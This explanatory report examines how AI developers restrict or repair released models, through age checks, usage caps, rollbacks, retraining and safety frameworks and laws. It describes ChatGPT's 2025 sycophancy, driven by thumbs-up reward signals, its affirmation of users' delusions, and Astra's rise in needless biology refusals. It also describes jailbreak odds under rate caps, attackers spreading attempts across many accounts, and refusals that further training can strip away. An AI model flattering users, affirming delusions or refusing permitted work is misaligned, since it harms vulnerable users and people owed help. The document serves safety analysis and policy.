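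Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, including fictional people and celebrities. It had about 20 million users in October 2025, roughly 10% of them minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A wrongful death lawsuit filed in 2024 alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn a 14-year-old boy into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued.

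On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. In the meantime it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams.

The ban was due to take effect 27 days after the announcement, about a year after the first lawsuit. The two-hour limit began on the day of the announcement, but Character.AI could probably have introduced it much earlier for users who had given their true age.

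Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A classifier that blocks harmful messages does not address this concern, because a teenager can become dependent on a chatbot through a long series of harmless ones. In an interview that CCStartup reposted from Mashable, Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, cited OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable. Bing had a similar fault, but Microsoft's remedy would have helped less here, because after a new session clears the model's text, the teenager still remembers the relationship and can resume it.

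The daily limit also made the ban less abrupt. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley warned that young people might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public warning. Character.AI said it was rolling out the ban slowly and had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety. The slower withdrawal prolonged the exposure but may have protected the users who were most attached, whereas delay in removing a dangerous feature usually only adds harm.

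### How Character.AI checked ages

Character.AI could restrict minors only if it knew which users were minors. It had relied on users to enter their date of birth, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warns that they can easily enter a false one. The company therefore built a model that estimates age partly from the kinds of characters a person chooses, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a copy of a report by The Verge. An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor can verify their age with a selfie through Persona, the company that also checks identities for OpenAI's trusted-access program. If the selfie doesn't confirm their age, they can submit a government document.

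These checks wrongly flagged some adults. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that some adults had been warned they would lose access to chat but could not find the option to prove their age, even after logging out, clearing stored data and updating the app. The company was introducing the option gradually, so some people faced restrictions before they could correct an error.

There is less evidence about minors who kept access despite the ban. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice about Character.AI in a US bankruptcy court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they objected that the ban covered only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it, and that it did not apply to Stories, one of the features still open to teenagers. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections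 in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) makes similar criticisms but gives no rate of evasion.

The notice gives a rough idea of how many minors the age checks had to identify. By March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts, and users had declared an age under 18 on more than 2.1 million of them, or about 10%. That figure leaves out children who gave a false date of birth, and the attorneys general thought the company had probably recorded many minors as adults.

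Selfie checks can also be fooled. In May, Fortune (2026) described children using makeup to pass online age checks, based on a report about the UK by the charity Internet Matters. The report did not test Character.AI, but Character.AI's selfie check could have the same weakness.

The ban probably reduced the time that many teenagers who gave their real age spent chatting with characters. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many moved to adult accounts or other chatbots, or on whether their mental health improved, so the remaining risk is unknown.

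The restriction may also not last. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It hopes to sell the platform and will close it if no suitable buyer appears, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). A new owner could drop the restriction because the company adopted it voluntarily. The attorneys general want any buyer to limit open-ended chats for minors and to use age checks that do not rely only on a declared birthdate.

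Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence that excluding minors ruins a chatbot business. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business was unsustainable even without them.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI also estimates users' ages, but mainly to change what ChatGPT will discuss. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced the system in January and listed signals such as account age, the times of day a user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to material such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. Parents can separately set hours when their child cannot use ChatGPT.

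An adult mistaken for a minor loses less at OpenAI than at Character.AI, because they can keep chatting with ChatGPT under tighter rules. This makes it easier for OpenAI to treat users as minors when it is unsure. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who resented having to give more personal information to correct the company's mistake. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

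An account can also change category later. If a new prediction moves an adult's account into the teenage version, the adult can verify their age at any time. Not all other accounts have this option.

The opposite mistake exposes minors to material meant for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, gives the only available error rate. At times, the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would affect about 12 million of them. In March, OpenAI indefinitely postponed a planned erotic chat mode, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical challenges.

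OpenAI has not published how often it mistakes adults for minors. Even a low rate would produce many errors, because most users are adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system misses 12% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults (an invented figure). It would flag 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also flag more adults.

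Teenagers who are correctly identified are still at risk if the teenage version of a chatbot works badly. OpenAI relaunched its teenage version of ChatGPT in August as ChatGPT for Teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, as OpenAI had promised. But parents' accounts received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

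### When a cap hinders an attacker

Caps can also hinder deliberate misuse by limiting how often someone can try to get past a safeguard. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table uses *p* = 0.001, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average.

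| Attacker's situation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One account, no cap | 1,000 | 63% |
| One account, 50 attempts in total | 50 | 5% |
| One account, 50 attempts a day for 20 days | 1,000 | 63% |
| One account, 50 attempts a day, banned after two days | 100 | 10% |
| Twenty accounts, 50 attempts each | 1,000 | 63% |

A daily cap thus mostly delays an attacker. It keeps the attacker's chances low only if the developer notices the failed attempts and bans the account before the attacker has made many more. An attacker with twenty accounts can switch between them instead of waiting, and some operators run networks of thousands of accounts.

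Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a wording that a classifier reliably blocks doesn't help an attacker, so the danger is lower than the formula suggests. But a skilled attacker learns from each failure, which raises *p* and makes the danger higher than the formula suggests. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, *p* is close to 1 for every request it covers, and a cap of 50 requests a day allows almost 50 harmful answers a day.

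The caps that developers set for billing are also much too loose to stop attackers from guessing repeatedly. In Anthropic's tests of its newest classifiers, attackers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts. If each attempt took a single request, someone limited to 50 requests a day would need almost 11 years to make that many. Anthropic's published API caps ranged from 50 to 4,000 requests a minute, so the same number would take 66 hours at the lowest cap and about 50 minutes at the highest, though monitoring might catch the attacker first.

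A developer that wanted to slow attackers substantially would need a cap low enough to interrupt many paying customers. It could interrupt fewer of them by applying the low cap only to new accounts or to accounts that have set off several warnings. A careful attacker could still spread attempts across accounts to keep each account below the threshold.

### Capping everyone while the culprits are unknown

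Caps are more useful when the developer knows that people are misusing its model but not who they are. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, for example, a company restores its old hourly limit on prompts after opposition forces use its agents against a small country. Other agents are working together to steal trade secrets about American computer chips, and nobody knows who is directing them.

The company cannot ban accounts it has not identified, so it limits use for everyone except the safety-critical customers on its allowlist. It also contacts safety-critical customers who are not on the list to discuss other systems they can switch to.

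The company can restore the old limit quickly because it has prepared a plan for this kind of misuse and has already decided whom to exempt. The limit also suits the danger because it would again halt the agents a few minutes into each hour. Someone could still use those minutes to write a convincing phishing email, and harmless businesses built on the agents would suffer for months.

Exemptions also give attackers a reason to break into the exempt accounts. O'Brien and colleagues also imagine a company whose model is giving out dangerous information, including a way to develop airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access for approved customers but withdraws the model from everyone because it decides that attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. An exemption is easier to justify when one stolen account can do only limited damage.

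### Which harms depend on volume

O'Brien and colleagues suggest limiting access to slow the production of misinformation, and filtering outputs to stop the spread of dangerous biological or chemical designs. The choice of measure depends on how much someone must use the model to cause the harm.

| Harm | Use needed to cause it | Likely effect of a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and political fake news | Many posts | Reduces the volume, unless the operator adds accounts |
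| Copying a model by training on its answers | Thousands to millions of answers | Raises the number of accounts needed |
| Attacks by agents that run continuously | Many steps over hours or days | Slows the attack and allows more time to detect it |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Repeated conversations over weeks | Reduces exposure if the limit reaches the right people |
| An amateur's weapons project | Dozens of answers over weeks or months | Very little, because ordinary use is much heavier |
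| A sexualised image of a particular person | One image | None for that person, though it may reduce the number of victims |
| A working exploit for a serious flaw | Possibly one answer | None once the attacker has the answer |

Anthropic estimates that an amateur would need dozens of answers to build a weapon. Even Bing's original cap of 50 turns a day would have allowed that many in one afternoon, and a cap strict enough to obstruct the project would make the model almost useless to everyone else. To prevent this kind of harm, the developer has to recognise what the person is asking for, however few questions they ask.

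## Changing the model's own behaviour: ChatGPT in 2025

Capping how many answers a person gets does not change what the answers contain. When the answers are harmful, the developer can change how the model behaves. OpenAI did this to ChatGPT twice in 2025. In April it dealt with an update that had made the chatbot flatter its users excessively, and in October it tried to improve replies to people in mental distress. Either fault could seriously hurt someone who was already unwell, though neither threatened a catastrophe.

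### Editing, rolling back and retraining

The quickest method is to edit the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The developer can also replace the model with an earlier version, called rolling back, or train the current model further. The times in the table are based on OpenAI's experience in 2025.

| Method | Time to effect | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the instructions | Hours | One product, such as ChatGPT | The fault stays in the weights, and the new wording may change other answers |
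| Rolling back | About a day | Everyone who uses the replaced version | Users lose the update's improvements and get the older version's faults back |
| Training further | Weeks to months | Everyone who gets the new version | The model may refuse harmless requests or get worse at unrelated tasks |

An edit to ChatGPT's instructions does not affect companies that use the same model through the API with their own instructions. Retraining can also reach only some of a model's users. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while its programming tool Codex kept the July version under the same name, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

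### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 25 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model "glazes too much", using slang for flattery, and promised a fix (post reproduced in PC Gamer, 2025).

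OpenAI monitored early use for two days and concluded on Sunday that the update was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old version back first. On Tuesday, Altman said OpenAI was still working on paid accounts, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

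The edit took about two days from Altman's post, and the rollback about four. OpenAI spent roughly half of that time deciding whether the update was bad enough to correct. The delay affected many people, since 500 million used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI edited the instructions before it fully understood the cause. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies from before and after the edit. The old version included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". In the new version, OpenAI told the model to be honest and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee blamed the old instructions, but the company later confirmed that this line had not caused the fault. The edit was a temporary workaround, because the tendency to flatter was still in the model's weights.

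### Why testing missed the fault

The fault came from training. OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and the company scores the answers on measures such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

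This can happen even if each score is useful. In an invented example, an honest answer gets 8 points on the main score and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the main score counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. The results of its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had probably encouraged the sycophancy, so this one was poorly suited to catching it.

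Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but this fault affected people using ChatGPT normally.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as dishonesty, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned trials with volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one in advance. The August 2026 update to ChatGPT came with a safety report, which suggests OpenAI has kept at least the promise to explain its updates.

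### What the rollback left in place

Restoring an earlier version also restores its faults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The rollback therefore probably removed the additional flattery but left the milder tendency that existed before the update.

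Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised this doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*. After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It first discussed how this might be metaphorically true, then said no evidence supported the literal claim, whereas Grok simply told her she was not. One question is weak evidence, but OpenAI's two accounts of the episode include no measurements of flattery before and after the rollback.

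### Retraining ChatGPT for people in distress

Sycophancy is especially dangerous when a user has delusions or is thinking about suicide. In 2025, Futurism reported that ChatGPT was still giving dangerous information to people who might be suicidal, nearly two months after a Stanford paper had described the failure. OpenAI had announced new safeguards in the meantime.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan, already under way, for improving such replies. Later that month, the company started testing a system that could switch temporarily, message by message, from the default model to one better suited to emotional topics. After users reacted strongly, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked.

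OpenAI released the retrained model on 3 October, 31 days after announcing the plan, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's replies. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them to train the model and measure its progress. If a user believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into their head, for instance, the model should take their fear seriously without confirming the belief.

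OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three kinds of results. It counts any reply that does not fully follow the guides as undesirable, so the term covers minor lapses as well as dangerous advice.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesirable replies in live use | Desirable replies in automated tests | Fall in undesirable replies according to clinicians |
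|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% before, 92% after | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% before, 91% after | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 50% before, 97% after | 42% |

The clinicians' figures compare the new model with GPT-4o, while the live and automated figures compare it with the 15 August version of GPT-5. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree about half the time, so the ratings are informative but rough.

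In the automated tests, AI models graded replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three categories. Undesirable replies fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional reliance. All three falls are larger than those the clinicians found. This may be partly because OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to evaluate it, and a model can learn to meet a written standard without satisfying every clinician.

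The choice of baseline may also explain some of the difference. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reports that campaigners put 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52. The campaigners probably tested the August version of GPT-5. If so, GPT-5 may have started out worse than GPT-4o, and part of the October improvement may only have made up for that. The evidence is weak, because a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the models were equally safe.

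### How much risk remained

OpenAI estimated that about 35 of every 100 undesirable replies about psychosis or suicide remained in live use. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 500 million weekly users it reported in April, that would be about 750,000 people a week. OpenAI reported how much undesirable replies fell but not how common they were in live use, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people still received one. The company warned that its estimates could change materially because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

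According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an MIT lab that had previously worked with OpenAI found that the new model responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

Psychologists from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK were more critical. According to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025), they found that the free version of ChatGPT still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice. The testers played characters such as a suicidal teenager and a person with symptoms of psychosis. Media Diversity Institute's *Growing Concerns of Link Between AI and Mental Health* reports that ChatGPT affirmed delusions, including one character's belief that they could walk through cars. ChatGPT gave some good advice on milder conditions, which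 the researchers thought might be due to OpenAI's work. Role plays like these can reveal failures that an average score hides, though a few of them aren't enough to establish how often a model fails.

These tests assess the model's replies, not the health of the people who receive them. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, but if it did, better replies may not be enough. OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

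OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training to recognise danger that becomes clear only gradually. In difficult tests with long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In October 2025, the company had estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The tests may differ, but the size of the later gain suggests that the earlier figure missed some weaknesses.

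The October update also coincided with a small loss of factual accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The rise in made-up answers is unlikely to be due to chance, given the number of questions, but it is unclear whether the distress training caused it. The model's score for avoiding prohibited extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925, while its scores in the other 12 prohibited categories improved.

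### Stronger refusals in GPT-6 Astra

Further training can make a model much more likely to refuse requests for severe misuse, such as hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths, though the test prompts favoured the newer model.

This gain came with a new model rather than a patch to the old one, so it does not show how quickly a developer could repair a model already in use.

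The refusals are also too weak to work alone. At a success rate of 8.5%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI ran these tests on the model without its outer classifiers, which would stop some of the attempts that get past the refusals.

OpenAI trained Astra to have a stricter setting for higher-risk accounts, in which it refuses most of the dual-use hacking requests it would normally accept. A similar setting covers biology. Training the model takes time, but once the setting exists, OpenAI can presumably apply it to a suspect account almost immediately. A wrongly flagged user loses some legitimate help but can still use the model for other work, so the error harms them less than a ban would.

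Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests, up from 94.3% for Sol, but unnecessary refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside organisation, also tested the biology safeguards. The version of Astra it tested blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Across a wider range of sensitive topics, however, OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. Retraining can therefore reduce unnecessary refusals overall while making the model less useful to some users, in this case biologists.

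### Hiding an ability or removing it

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not remove the knowledge needed to carry them out, because the model can earn the training reward by learning to recognise and decline them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can bring those abilities back.

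Astra has hidden abilities of this kind. OpenAI tested it on requests for code that proves a software flaw can be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access tier for vetted users. OpenAI wants defenders to have this ability, so it has a reason to hide it from the public instead of removing it. Removal would be safer against jailbreaks, but vetted users would lose it too.

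Researchers are still looking for a way to make refusals sturdier without other drawbacks. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training small open-weight models to refuse, using three such models. They wanted refusals that did not depend on a few fragile parts of the model, left its general abilities intact and could be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three. A developer repairing a released model should therefore expect to compromise on at least one.

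Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. A model may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because unlearning has suppressed its answers without removing the knowledge. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) therefore also tests models after further training to see whether the knowledge returns.

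Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* removed documents related to dangerous biology from the data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents, and in one version a classifier decided which of those to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the paper found no loss of unrelated abilities.

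The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Several hundred steps are consistently enough for attackers to undo existing safeguards added after the original training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool supplied it.

Filtering cannot repair a model already in use, because the developer has to train a replacement from scratch. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explores concentrating a chosen kind of knowledge in particular weights during training so that the developer can remove it later. As with Astra's stricter setting, the developer has to prepare the model in advance. The researchers tested the idea only on small models and with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as the ability to use Spanish, so it is unknown whether it would work on a leading model.

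## What company frameworks and laws say about restricting a released model

In most of these cases, the developer itself decided whether and how soon to restrict its model. Some developers have published frameworks that describe how they will make such decisions for the most serious dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks. These frameworks include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

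In these three frameworks, the companies define dangerous levels of ability and describe how they will protect a model that reaches one. Their more detailed promises are about what happens before release. OpenAI, for example, will not release a model with "High" abilities until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The companies promise much less about what they will do if a model crosses a threshold, or its safeguards fail, after release.

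The frameworks also leave out most everyday harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ChatGPT's flattery, Grok's sexualised images and Character.AI's chats with teenagers fall far below that threshold.

### What the three developers promise

| Developer | Operative words | Deadline for restricting a released model | Who decides | Restriction or withdrawal |
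|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Will "maintain or improve on" its current protections against weapons misuse | None | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Left open |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Will "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" if evidence suggests they are failing | None, but an urgent case can go on a fast track | The chief executive or a person they designate; the board can reverse the decision | Left open, with a preference for "targeted and non-disruptive" steps |
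| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Mitigations "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" | None | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Left open |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to be more specific. Version 2.2, from May 2025, covered what the company would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than it could put in place immediately. Anthropic would "act promptly" and start with interim measures, such as blocking answers, sending requests on a dangerous subject to a less capable model, or making its monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers. If none was safe enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one.

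That sequence put measures short of withdrawal first and stated when they would no longer be enough, though "promptly" set no deadline. The current version, 3.4, omits the sequence. Anthropic still uses one of the measures, passing requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but no longer promises to follow the steps in order.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the danger remaining from all its released models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. Anthropic also promises extra analysis between reports, but only when it releases a significantly more capable model or uses a riskier one internally. A newly discovered jailbreak of an older model does not trigger this analysis. The company can act at any time,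 and says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, but its managers alone decide whether to do so.

OpenAI comes closest to having an emergency procedure. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, normally reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the chief executive. If a severe risk develops quickly, for example because of new information about a model's safety, the group can handle the case urgently while its chair arranges an "immediate reaction as needed" with the company's leaders. The leaders can also act without the group, so they don't have to wait for its review before restricting a model.

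OpenAI lists the time it takes to patch a newly known jailbreak as one possible measure of how well its safeguards work, but sets no target for it. In the same version of its framework, it gave safety drills a lower priority and put more effort into continuous testing of its safeguards. Testing can find a jailbreak, but a drill better shows whether the right people can meet and agree on a response within hours.

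*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of OpenAI's framework was under way. OpenAI was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", and does not appear to have published a replacement.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance. It covers less extreme disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It describes an incident response plan under which staff judge an incident's severity, contain it "if necessary", find the cause and work on a lasting repair. The description gives no time limit for containment.

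For each release, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. Those conditions could serve as triggers for restricting the model. For instance, if OpenAI accepts a risk because experts need many hours to find a jailbreak, a public jailbreak that anyone can copy would remove that justification. But OpenAI does not commit to a particular restriction when such a condition occurs.

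Google DeepMind lists jailbreak patching, user verification and account moderation among its possible safeguards, and reviews its risk assessments both before and after release. If a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public, the company "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities, but it does not promise to restrict the model at the same time. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement and calls the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph and names no office or person.

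All three companies may also consider what their competitors are doing. Google may judge a release less risky if a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements in that situation, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve a risk report that relies heavily on such comparisons. A danger that would have justified a restriction may therefore no longer justify it after a competitor releases a model.

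### The European power to demand a restriction

The European Union can overrule a developer's judgement. Under its AI Act, the European Commission supervises companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its basic duties under the Act, mitigate a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This power took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did.

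A provider that does not comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can demand mitigation only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office, which does this work, can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. *Article 93* lets the provider offer its own repairs during the dialogue, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

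Mitigation could include many of the measures companies have used voluntarily, such as adding a new classifier or checking users' identities before they can use a dangerous ability. Lawfare describes restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model as the most extreme use of the power. Even a recall would not remove the copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Article 93 is better suited to a provider that refuses to repair a lasting fault than to an emergency, because an evaluation and a dialogue are likely to take far longer than the hours or days in which a public jailbreak can spread. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 93 yet. The Commission's investigation of X over Grok falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

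Providers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to take appropriate measures if they can no longer consider a model's systemic risk acceptable. These may include adding safeguards or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. This commitment is clearer than any in the three company frameworks, but like them it has no deadline.

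The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

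The Act requires providers to report possible corrective measures along with the incident. A provider therefore has to consider a repair, but it can meet the reporting deadline before carrying one out.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Anthropic, which supported the law, explains that developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The limit is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a general limit of 72 hours.

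A developer could meet a reporting deadline without restricting or changing the model. The report may help officials press for a repair, but meeting the deadline does not reduce the risk. When the US government wanted Fable 5 restricted in June 2026, it used export controls rather than a reporting requirement.

SB 53 may not require developers to report many dangerous discoveries. It mainly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. If researchers found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that nobody had used yet, the developer would probably not have to tell California, even though a quick restriction could prevent the most harm at that stage.

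California's SB 53 could make a company's own promises enforceable. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and face fines if they break it. If a developer promised in its framework to contain a severe jailbreak within 24 hours, the state could fine it for taking a week.

The same penalty gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI divides its two frameworks similarly. Companies have ordinary reasons to separate these documents, since the laws define risks differently than the companies do and change at different times. But the separation also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that regulators enforce.

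### Preset triggers or discretion

Supporters of preset triggers want developers to decide before release what evidence will lead to a restriction, and how soon. Their main reason is that a company loses money and annoys customers when it restricts a popular model, so it is tempted to wait for more evidence. Even a company acting in good faith takes time to decide, as happened with the flattering ChatGPT update. Setting a trigger settles part of the decision in advance and lets outsiders check whether the company kept its word.

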